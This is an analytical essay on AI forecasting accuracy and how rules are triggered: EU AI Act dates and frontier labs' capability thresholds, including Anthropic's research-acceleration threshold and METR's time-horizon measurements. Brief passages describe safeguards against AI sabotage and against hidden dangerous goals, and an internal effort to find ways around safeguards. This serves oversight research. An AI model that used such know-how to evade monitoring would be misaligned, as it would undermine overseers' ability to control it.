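Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem about the distribution of prime numbers, working with the AI model Claude (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A group of independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers the next day and found every step valid. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another Millennium problem,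 on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

Later surveys did no better. The writer Benjamin Todd, in a review of forecasts from the past 18 months (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026), cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median date for such a solution was about 2054. Todd himself had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

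We can learn very little about question format from this miss, however. The 27-year forecast averages both formats. If the two halves differed from the combined figure in the same proportions as they did for HLMI, the fixed-probabilities half forecast about 19 years and the fixed-years half about 38. The first is nearer to the actual three years, as the shorter of two overestimates had to be. The implied probabilities hardly differ. Assuming a constant hazard, a 19-year midpoint gives about a 10% chance of a solution within three years, and a 38-year midpoint gives about 5%. Their squared errors are about 0.80 and 0.90, so both forecasts were poor.

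Singling out this question is also an example of the selection problem, since it gets attention because the answer came early. With 39 tasks in the survey, a few surprises of this size would be normal even for good forecasters. The order is harder to excuse, because researchers expected AI to do this task last, after wiring a new house and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper, and it was among the first of the difficult tasks that AI managed.

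Fixed-date forecasts can also give a biased sample if they are scored before they are due. In 2025 the median expert surveyed by Murphy and colleagues gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. This has already happened, so the forecast can be scored, at 0.16, which looks respectable. If it had not happened, nobody could have scored the forecast for another 14 years. Scoring early therefore covers mostly forecasts of events that happened. The 2016 tasks avoid this bias only because the full ten years are up.

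A fixed-date score also doesn't reflect how early the event came. The expert who said 60% by 2040 would score 0.16 whether the proof appeared in 2026 or in December 2039. If someone names a year instead, readers can see that the forecast was off by, say, 14 years.

### The Olympiad and the tournament of 2022

The Olympiad is a cleaner test of date forecasts, because it runs every year and its medal standards are public. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts when an AI would win a gold medal, as part of its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The superforecasters' median year was 2035 and the AI experts' was 2030.

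AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 of 42 points in 2025, enough for gold. This happened only three years after the two groups made their forecasts. The superforecasters' date was ten years too late, and the experts' was five years too late. Both groups answered the same question in the same format, so the five-year gap comes from differences between the groups. That gap is comparable to the gap between formats in some of the AI surveys, so one question can seem more accurate than another because better forecasters answered it.

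The ledger, by contrast, tracks high-profile public predictions, and most of those it has settled were too early. Of the five settled by September 2026, four were wrong for that reason, including the claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Six others were still open. A bold claim with a short deadline can be proved wrong as soon as the deadline passes, while a cautious claim with a distant date can be proved wrong before then only if the event comes early. Whether forecasters look prone to hype or timid therefore depends on which kind of claim fills the scorecard.

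### Levels forecast one year ahead

The third kind of question, how capable AI will be by a fixed date, has the best short-run record. In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. The research group Epoch AI helped analyse the results.

| Measure | Level when forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
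| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Where two starting levels appear, OpenAI's o3 model raised the score while the survey was getting under way.

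Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. That is much better than the mathematics dates, but the comparison is unfair because these forecasters were looking one year ahead at numbers they could already extrapolate. They were also unusually bullish, with half expecting HLMI by 2030. Nobody asked them when FrontierMath would reach 40%, so we can't tell from the survey whether they would have been just as accurate about a date.

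Accuracy on the questions that have come due is little help in judging who is right about HLMI. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later, and the later group's small lead was not meaningful.

The revenue forecast was the worst. Part of the error came from a stale baseline, since the question used OpenAI's August 2024 figure of $4.7 billion. The median forecaster expected 3.4 times that amount. Multiplying the better figure for the end of 2024, $6.4 billion, by 3.4 gives about $22 billion, still far short of actual revenue. A number printed in the question evidently matters, but the larger surprise was that revenue grew to 4.8 times its previous level in a year.

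Survey respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models during the year. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for biological and other weapons risks. All three ratings went up. The average squared error is 0.26, no better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% on every question, though three questions are too few to judge accuracy.

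### Too late, and less late

The claim that most forecasts of AI expected progress too late is easy to confuse with the claim that forecasts from one question format were less late than those from the other.

The first has solid support for the past two years. In Todd's review, superforecasters underestimated progress the most, followed by the public and then AI experts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In August 2025, Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. That was higher than most forecasts, but the best score had already reached 94% by September 2026. According to Todd, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of the forecasts landed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

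There are exceptions even over this period. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. The AI 2027 scenario also predicted faster progress than has occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo first estimated that actual progress was 65% as fast as in the scenario, then raised this to about 75%, while Todd estimates 70–90%. But the scenario underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion annualised for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Forecasters who expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now were right.

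The first claim is weaker over the longer run. Researchers in 2016 expected progress to be slower than it was in language, code and mathematics, and faster than it was in games and robotics. The dates by which they gave tasks a 50% chance of being achieved were about right across all the tasks that have come due.

On the second claim, the 2016 tasks are the only public case in which random halves of one group answered in different formats and the outcomes are now known. The two formats tied, though a few disputed verdicts could put either one ahead. The best-supported difference is that people who named years were too sure about their 90% dates. Todd's review, the Olympiad and the mathematics problem don't test the claim, because none of them had comparable people forecasting the same thing in both formats.

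The fixed-probabilities dates for HLMI may still prove more accurate simply because they are earlier, and recent experience makes that plausible. But that is a reason to move every forecast earlier, whatever its format. On the 2026 panel, the same reasoning would favour the forecast of a level over the named date.

Another difference between HLMI and the tasks in the 2016 survey, and the most important one, is that the gap between the halves was large for HLMI but small for many of the tasks. The fixed-probabilities half gave HLMI about a 7% chance of arriving within ten years, estimated by drawing a straight line from zero, and the other half gave it 1%. HLMI did not arrive, so both forecasts score almost perfectly.

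The next due date will also provide little evidence about which format gives better forecasts. In the 2023 survey, the fixed-probabilities half gave HLMI about a 23% chance within ten years, and the fixed-years half gave it 10%. Suppose an observer initially thinks the two forecasts are equally likely to be right. If HLMI has not arrived by October 2033, the observer should be about 54% confident in the fixed-years forecast, which gave that outcome a 90% chance, compared with 77% for the other forecast. If HLMI has arrived, the observer should be about 70% confident in the fixed-probabilities forecast.

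## What triggers AI rules now: dates, conditions and capability thresholds

Legislators and AI companies have had to write rules before most forecasts of AI progress can be checked. Each rule needs a trigger, a condition fixed in advance that puts the rule into effect. The trigger can be a date, an event such as the publication of a technical standard, or a capability that AI has reached. The European Union's main AI law uses mostly dates, although the European Commission tried to replace some of them with an event. The leading AI companies' safety policies use capabilities, and the companies themselves judge whether their AI has reached them.

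### A deadline that moved by sixteen months

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. Bans on certain practices applied from 2 February 2025, and rules for general-purpose AI models from 2 August 2025. Most of the rest applied from 2 August 2026, and the duties for many "high-risk" systems were due to start on the same day. Euronews (2025) lists analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications among the high-risk uses. A hiring tool is high-risk because of what employers use it for, regardless of how capable it is.

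Companies can most easily show that they comply by following harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI, due by April 2025. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, the standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

In November 2025 the Commission therefore proposed a conditional start. According to *Digital omnibus on AI*, by the law firm CMS, the countdown to the rules applying would start when the Commission confirmed that standards, common specifications or its own guidelines were available. If it never did, the rules would apply from a fixed latest date. Parliament and the member states dropped the condition and kept the latest dates, which are now in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

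| High-risk systems | Original start | Start under the proposal | Start as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after confirmation, 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after confirmation, 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

Under the condition, companies would not have had to meet requirements that nobody had yet spelled out, and the rules could have started sooner than under a fixed date. An earlier start was unlikely, though. For hiring tools, the rules would have started before the latest date only if the Commission had confirmed before 2 June 2027 that the condition was met. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management. The Commission could have relied on its own guidelines instead, but then it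 would have been judging whether its own work was good enough to trigger the rules.

A fixed date gives companies more notice than the condition, which guaranteed them only six months. They learned in July 2026 that the hiring rules would start in December 2027, more than 16 months later. In the regulation's preamble, the legislators still ask the Commission to have the standards ready, "to ensure legal certainty and to avoid further delays". If the standards are late again, the rules will apply without them unless the legislators move the date a second time.

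Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that postponing those demands gave legislators more time without fixing them.

A date is useful as a trigger because everyone knows it, but in this case nobody knew the date for eight months. The amendment was published on 24 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The law firm Garrigues called this the very last minute. Until then, a company with a hiring tool had to prepare for August or count on the delay passing in time.

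A fixed start date can also encourage developers to sell systems early. The regulation exempts a high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules start, unless its design later changes significantly, so the exemption depends on an event as well as a date. Selling one unit is enough to cover later units of the same type and model, so a developer has a good reason to make a first sale by 1 December 2027.

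A 16-month delay to a rule on CV-sorting software matters mainly to the people whose applications the software sorts in the meantime. The same delay to a rule about dangerous capabilities would be much more serious. If the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about twentyfold in 16 months, and a date set beforehand would not account for that growth.

### Twice the normal pace of progress

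Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ties safeguards to AI capabilities. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. One of its thresholds concerns AI that automates research, for now specifically AI research.

Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also considers it met if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which has three parts:

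- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. "Sustained" means over at least three generations of models.
- Automated research or engineering must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Extra staff or computing power would not count.
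- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

"Twice as fast" means two years of progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency both triple, a ninefold gain in effective compute. At double the pace, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. This differs from doubling researchers' productivity, which does not necessarily double progress. Anthropic clarified the distinction in April 2026 because readers could have taken the February version of the policy either way.

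Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to running ambitious security research projects, logging all critical AI development work, using AI to search the logs for threats from people or AI systems, and systematically assessing its models for dangerous goals. It will also publish Risk Reports on all of this and have at least one outside expert review them.

GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's first policy promised to pause development and deployment if safeguards were not ready for the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones could set the pace. Its stricter measures, such as security against top state-backed attackers, are now recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The argument is coherent,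 but reaching a capability threshold now mostly triggers work the company had already planned.

Some of that work has its own dates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that does at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty. The goal was due on 1 January 2027, and Anthropic completed it on 6 October 2026, five weeks before it declared the threshold met. If the work had been set to start only when the threshold was met, it would have finished late.

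Deadlines also serve as a backup to capability tests. Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, whatever its models can do. It also has to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. An earlier version of its policy required tests every three months. Anthropic finished one round three days late and then lengthened the interval to six months, arguing that rushing makes the tests worse.

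A fixed reporting interval becomes less effective when progress speeds up. In Anthropic's example, effective compute grows threefold in six months at the normal pace and ninefold at double that pace. A six-month gap between reports therefore leaves three times as much growth unreported once the threshold for acceleration has been met.

### Met by expectation

Anthropic used the prospectus for its stock-market listing to disclose that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the relevant paragraph. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress.

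The day before, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic act on an expectation. This is sensible because benchmarks show how fast progress was when the tested models were being built, so a company that waits for them will always respond late.

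An expectation is a forecast, but Anthropic left out most of what a forecaster would have to state. The policy does not specify how likely a doubling must be for Anthropic to "expect" it, or the period in which it has to happen. Someone who saw a 20% chance of a doubling within six months and a 60% chance within two years could honestly say that they expect one or that they don't. Anthropic's filing also does not name the future models or give the size and date of the acceleration it expects from them. Anthropic also had METR remove forecasts for future models from its published assessment, so outsiders cannot check the basis for the decision.

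Measuring the acceleration would not have settled the matter either. Anthropic's August Risk Report put it at "less than a factor of 2". METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by 15 July, though METR still considered it plausible that it had. METR's separate estimates of the speed-up vary far too widely to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

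METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, so the dispute is about when the warning came. But if METR's suspicion is right, Anthropic took almost four months to declare that it had crossed a threshold.

### Five times as fast, or "substantially" faster

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both set thresholds for the danger of AI improving itself, but they measure it differently. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had two levels. A model reached the lower one, "High", if it helped every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, measured against their work in 2024. OpenAI then had to protect the model against theft to a higher standard.

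AI could reach the upper level, "Critical", if OpenAI had an AI agent that was a superhuman research scientist, which OpenAI called a leading sign. It could also do so if AI had produced a whole generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and had kept this up for several months, which OpenAI called a lagging sign. OpenAI was then to halt further development until it had worked out adequate safeguards. The lagging sign would appear long after the faster pace began. In OpenAI's example, a generation takes four weeks at that pace, so if "several months" means three, the company would have built about three new generations of models before the test was met.

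OpenAI tied its checks to models, testing each frontier model before release. An internal safety group advised the company's leadership, which made the decision. Checks timed to release miss risks from a model that a company uses internally for a long time beforehand, and an acceleration of AI research would begin with such internal use. OpenAI's framework partly addressed this by also covering agents deployed only inside the company if they were a substantial advance.

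Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its September 2025 version, included a capability level for models that have been used to make AI development "substantially" faster than in the past, but it put no number on "substantially". The company also ran early-warning tests with a lower and more useful threshold, an alert level set so that a model would set off the alert before it could reach the dangerous level between rounds of tests.

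In the first version of the framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning, the further training that follows the main run. Unlike a fixed schedule, the sixfold rule leads to more frequent tests when effective compute grows faster. If effective compute grows ninefold every year, a test is due about every ten months. If it grows ninefold every six months, a test is due about every five.

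An alert level works only if the company knows how much capability a given amount of growth will add. Anthropic's policy once had a similar margin, also a sixfold increase, but the company admitted in October 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin. It explained that its techniques could not predict capability gains confidently, so it relied on rough predictions.

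### Asking developers for a date

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for developers to make a forecast. Developers can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and its safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models. Signatories define systemic risk tiers, or levels of risk, for their models and describe the safeguards for each.

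Developers also have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. This is a milestone-anchored question that only the developer answers. The answer may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys and combined forecasts. Developers have to explain their reasoning, including their assumptions and uncertainty.

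A distribution is much more useful to a regulator than a range, the other permitted form, because it shows the chance that the next tier will arrive within any period that matters. A range such as "early 2027 to late 2028" does not show this unless the developer states how likely the date is to fall inside it. Even then, the range may well be too narrow, as ranges in the laboratory experiments usually were.

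Survey forecasts also depend on question format. Two developers citing different halves of the 2023 survey could give dates 17 years apart for a 50% chance of HLMI.

Developers submit their frameworks to the Commission's AI Office. The Code asks them to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The public may therefore never see or score the estimates, which is a pity because forecasts by the people who decide what to train next would be interesting to check.

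The Code has less legal force than a harmonised standard, because under the amended AI Act developers who follow such a standard are presumed to comply with the Act, while those who follow the Code are not. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write standards for general-purpose models.

Lawmakers often use proxies that are easier to measure than capabilities to decide which developers face the heaviest duties. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. California's SB 53 reserves its strictest rules for developers that exceed 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue.

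### Who gets to say that it has happened

The triggers differ most in how much they leave to the judgement of the party that has to obey them.

| Trigger | Who decides that it is met | Warning it gives | Main way it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, fixed date | Nobody has to | More than 16 months for hiring tools | Legislators postpone it, or companies launch early to avoid it |
| AI Act, proposed condition | The Commission | 6 or 12 months | Standards come late and the latest date applies anyway |
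| Anthropic's research threshold | Its chief executive and a designated officer | None guaranteed, but an expectation is enough | The company notices late or sets the bar for "expect" too high |
| OpenAI's "Critical" level (2025) | Its leadership, on internal advice | None if only the lagging sign appears | Several generations of models arrive before the sign does |
| Google DeepMind's alert level (2025) | The company | Until the next round of tests | A model improves faster than the margin allows |
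| Code of Practice estimate | The developer estimates and the AI Office reviews | As much as the forecast gives | The range has no probability attached |

Outside review could make up for some of this. Anthropic's policy requires an external reviewer to examine a Risk Report that covers "highly capable" models if Anthropic has significantly redacted it. But a model counts as highly capable only once Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the research threshold, so the company's own judgement determines when the policy requires outside review. A trust that helps to oversee the company can ask for a review earlier, and Anthropic has also voluntarily invited METR in.

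One such review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic was not obliged to act on this conclusion, because its chief executive and designated officer make the decisions and reviewers only advise.

Thresholds also change. Postponing the AI Act's deadline took the Parliament and the Council eight months, but Anthropic's board can change the company's policy after consulting the trust, and the company published five versions between February and July 2026. The research threshold changed more than once in that period, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on the latest update. The April clarification was an improvement, and a company that learns more about a risk should be able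 to correct its definitions. But a forecast of when AI will meet a threshold becomes out of date as soon as the threshold changes, even if AI progresses exactly as the forecaster expected.

Anthropic has tried one way around thresholds that are hard to judge. In February 2026, under the previous version of the policy, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold of the time, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage by AI for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Comparing a new model with an old one is much easier than deciding whether the pace of research has doubled. In the current policy, Anthropic suggests extending this idea by adding earlier or more easily measured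 thresholds that would trigger lighter versions of the same safeguards.

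## Which forecast a policy trigger needs: a worked decision

Whether a rule should take effect on a set date or when AI reaches a given capability depends largely on how long the rule takes to put into practice. A regulator that can switch off a service within a week needs little foresight, but one that has to pass a law, hire inspectors and design tests needs a forecast that covers the years this will take.

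### The chance of being caught unprepared

Suppose a government is building a licensing system for advanced AI that will be ready in L years. If HLMI arrives sooner, the system will not exist yet. The government can spend an amount C now on stopgap protection, which would avoid a loss B if HLMI arrived during the gap. The probability of that is F(L), the height of the cumulative distribution at the end of the lead time. On average the stopgap therefore saves F(L) × B, and it is worth buying when

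F(L) > C/B.

If the stopgap costs €2 billion and would avoid a loss of €10 billion, the threshold is 20%. The government does not need to know the most likely year or anything about the curve after year L.

A median year does not supply this number. If the 50% year falls after the end of the lead time, the government learns only that F(L) is below 50%. That settles the decision only if the protection costs at least half of the loss it would avoid. If it costs less, the government needs the lower part of the curve, which a median year leaves out.

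B is the loss that the measure would avoid, which can be much smaller than the whole loss. If a disaster would cost €100 billion and the stopgap has a one-in-ten chance of preventing it, B is €10 billion. Using the whole loss instead makes nearly every precaution look worthwhile, because nearly every precaution costs far less than a catastrophe. Sarma and colleagues make a similar complaint about the argument that preparing too late costs more than preparing too early. They say that, taken to extremes, it can justify almost any level of spending.

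They also list easily overlooked costs of acting early, such as compliance costs that small companies can't afford, barriers to open-source development, and research that nobody starts. A government that counts only its own spending in C will set its threshold too low.

### Ten years of lead time and a 20% threshold

Based on the 2023 survey's medians, F(10) is 10% if researchers give probabilities and about 23% if they name years. With a 20% threshold, a government would buy the stopgap if it had asked for years but wait if it had asked for probabilities.

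| Lead time | Fixed-probabilities half | Fixed-years half | Decision at a 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10% | about 5% | Wait on either figure |
| 10 years | about 23% | 10% | Act on 23%, wait on 10% |
| 20 years | 50% | 30% | Act on either figure |

At this threshold, the question format changes the decision only for lead times between about nine and 15 years. With a ten-year lead time, it changes the decision only when the loss avoided is between about four and ten times the cost.

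When the trigger falls between the two forecasts, averaging them is an unreliable way to decide. The mean of 10% and 23% is about 17%, which is below the 20% trigger, so a government using the average would wait unless it was about three times as confident in the 23% as in the 10%. But the survey's published curve, which averages everyone's probabilities, reaches 20% in 2031, eight years after the survey, so a government using that curve would act.

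The two possible mistakes also have different costs. If the true probability is 10%, buying the stopgap costs €2 billion and saves €1 billion on average, a net loss of €1 billion. If it is 23%, waiting keeps the €2 billion but gives up an average saving of €2.3 billion, a net loss of €0.3 billion. Buying wrongly therefore costs about three times as much as waiting wrongly. A high enough B would make waiting the more expensive mistake.

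The survey is also three years old. For a ten-year period starting in December 2026, and given that HLMI has not arrived, the same medians give about 27% and 14%, still on opposite sides of the threshold. Their average is now just over 20%. Since most AI forecasts over the past two years have predicted progress too late, acting looks slightly better here.

Whether to start the ten-year licensing system itself is a separate decision. If HLMI arrives within ten years, the system will be late even if work starts today. Starting now, instead of w years from now, helps only if HLMI arrives after the earlier completion date but before the later one, and the probability of that is

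F(L + w) − F(L).

For a delay of one year, this is about 2.7% on the fixed-probabilities medians and 2% on the fixed-years medians. If the system would avoid the same €10 billion loss, a year's delay costs about €270 million or €200 million on average. The two formats give similar figures because their curves rise at similar rates around year ten, even though one is much higher. A government that has been told "10% or 23%" may therefore be unable to decide on the stopgap but still have a clear answer on when to start the licensing system.

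Cheap preparation can avoid the dispute in the same way. Suppose drafting the law and training inspectors now costs €200 million and cuts the lead time from ten years to five. The saving is €10 billion × (F(10) − F(5)), which is about €1.3 billion on one set of medians and €500 million on the other, both well above the cost. Sarma and colleagues recommend putting such investments first, including technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems and international forums, because they are useful whenever transformative AI arrives.

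### How far below the danger level

With a capability trigger, the government does not need a date. It needs to know how quickly AI gets from the trigger to the danger level, meaning the capability at which harm becomes possible if the safeguards are not in place. If capability doubles every D months and the safeguards take P months to set up, capability grows by a factor of

2^(P/D)

while people are setting them up, so the trigger has to sit at least that far below the danger level.

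| Time the safeguards take (P) | Capability doubles every 7 months | Capability doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 |
| 24 months | 11 | 102 |

Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months for METR's time horizons in November 2026. The median expert on the 2026 panel expected a doubling time close to seven months until the end of the year.

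If the government sets its trigger for one doubling time and the real one is different, the warning it gets is

P × (real doubling time) / (assumed doubling time).

If safeguards take 12 months to prepare, a trigger set to allow that much time when capability doubles every seven months would give only about six months of warning (12 × 3.6/7) when capability doubles every 3.6 months. The safeguards would be ready about six months too late.

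Suppose, purely for illustration, that the danger level is a 50% time horizon of 160 hours, or four working weeks. METR has not named this as a danger level. The trigger for safeguards that take 12 months to put in place should then be 49 hours if the doubling time is seven months, and 16 hours if it is 3.6 months. In November, the best public models reached 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At the current pace, they will reach 49 hours in about three months and 160 hours in about nine.

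A government with its trigger at 49 hours would therefore still be waiting, though it already has too little time to prepare the safeguards. With a trigger at 16 hours, it would have started work earlier. If the safeguards take two years, the trigger should have been at about 1.6 hours. AI had passed that level by August 2025, when METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at around 2 hours and 17 minutes.

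The formula holds only if the doubling time stays the same while people set up the safeguards, and Cotra gives a reason to doubt that it will. She estimates that AI must speed up researchers' own work roughly four to nine times to double the overall pace of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Keeping up the faster pace then takes more and more help from AI as easy ideas run out. She infers, with great uncertainty, that researchers at Anthropic already work about ten times as fast as they would without AI, and she warns that the acceleration could compound. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to 1.8, a trigger set at a tenth of the danger level would again give only six months of warning.

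A rule can have several triggers, because some measures take much less time to carry out than others. A company that needs a month to halt deployment could set that trigger as little as a factor of 1.2 below the danger level, if it measured capability perfectly. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a significant buffer between the capability that developers must report and the capability that triggers a pause. If officials need a year after the report to decide what to do, the formula puts the reporting threshold a factor of about ten below the pause threshold at the current pace.

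### What the measurement can't show

A capability trigger can be no more reliable than the test used to check it. In March, the 95% interval around METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra. The 16-hour trigger is well inside this interval, so nobody could have said with much confidence whether the model had reached it. The interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or 13 months of progress at the November pace.

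The main reason was that METR was running out of hard tasks. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Its November update added much longer tasks, but adding them gets more expensive as AI improves. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires 3,200 hours of skilled work. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, so does the cost of testing at the frontier.

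Changing the tasks can also change the trend. When METR (2026) updated its task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR attributes the drop to a slightly different spread of difficulty in the new tasks. For safeguards that take a year, the required factor rises from about 10 to 17. If a government had written either number into law, the law would have depended on which tasks METR happened to choose.

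Errors in the level of the horizons matter too. ErnestScribbler found that METR's horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, which at the current pace amounts to more than four months of warning. Counting failed human attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raises the horizons by 28–47%. If this correction is right, AI is one to two months further along than METR's figures suggest.

To allow for the larger error, a government would have to lower its trigger by another factor of 2.3. At the current pace, the trigger for 12-month safeguards would then be a factor of 23 below the danger level. For the one-month pause, the measurement error matters more than the lead time, since it raises the factor from 1.2 to 2.8.

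Testing also takes time. METR needs at least one to two weeks per model, publishes time horizons only for models that are already public, and skips some releases. In May it had no figures for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, and it asked readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. If two months pass between a company's first use of a model and a published measurement, the safeguards effectively take 14 months instead of 12, and the required factor rises from 10 to about 15.

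All of these problems concern the tasks METR can measure well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did poorly on work that requires judgement. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A trigger based on coding tasks would give a false alarm to someone worried about AI that sets its own research direction.

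The false alarm could come very early. Naam calculates that, for the same models, 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's scale are 33 times those OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times those Google reports. At the November pace, horizons take about a year and a half to grow by a factor of 33. Naam also finds that the gap has been growing, so subtracting a fixed delay would not correct for it.

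METR saw Anthropic's confidential evidence about the acceleration of its research, but reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised an earlier version of Anthropic's policy for defining a "dramatic acceleration" quite precisely without indicating how the company would measure it. Anthropic has since rewritten the definition, but a precise definition still does not provide a way to test whether it has been met.

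The danger level needs evidence as well. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes working backwards from the expected harm of misuse, given how attackers could cause harm and how the developer releases the model. This would tie the danger level to the same loss that goes into C/B. The paper proposes a minimum threshold for cyberattacks, but says that data on biological risks is scarcer and that expert estimates of how much AI would help at each stage of an attack are missing. A threshold set at a tenth of the danger level can't be calculated until the danger level is known.

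### Dates, triggers and planning for a wide range

A great advantage of capability triggers is that people who disagree about dates can still agree on them. Someone who expects month-long AI projects next year and someone who expects them in 2045 can both accept that safeguards should be ready by then. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) points out that such thresholds let people decide who acts and how without predicting when. It adds that governments have to settle who will act, and with what authority, resources and expertise, well before AI crosses the threshold. Settling this early also shortens P. If half of a year's work is finished beforehand, the required factor at the current pace falls from 10 to about 3.

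Sarma and colleagues are more sceptical, noting that AI has passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks without any single milestone dramatically changing policy. They conclude that officials should use indicators to structure their ongoing assessment and should not commit to specific responses in advance. The history supports a different conclusion about as well, because legislators had not tied any rule to those exams, so nothing was supposed to happen when AI passed them. Sarma and colleagues' stronger argument is that capability thresholds are hard to specify and that people dispute what they mean once AI reaches them, as happened with Anthropic's research threshold.

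Sarma and colleagues also match triggers to policies. Security measures should respond to demonstrated capabilities, support for research should continue whatever the forecasts, and help for displaced workers can respond to observed job losses. In the formula, a policy that waits for job losses has its trigger at the danger level, so it gives no warning. They recognise this problem and want governments to build retraining capacity and set money aside years before they need either.

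Dates suit this kind of slow preparation. A ministry can budget for a date, recruit for it and tell companies about it, and it is clear whether 2 December 2027 has arrived. But a date in a law doesn't change when the forecast behind it does. If a parliament had relied on Kokotajlo's August forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher, it might have passed a law in September 2026 to take effect at the start of 2029. In November, Lifland and colleagues moved the forecast to 2027, and by that forecast the law would have taken effect more than a year too late.

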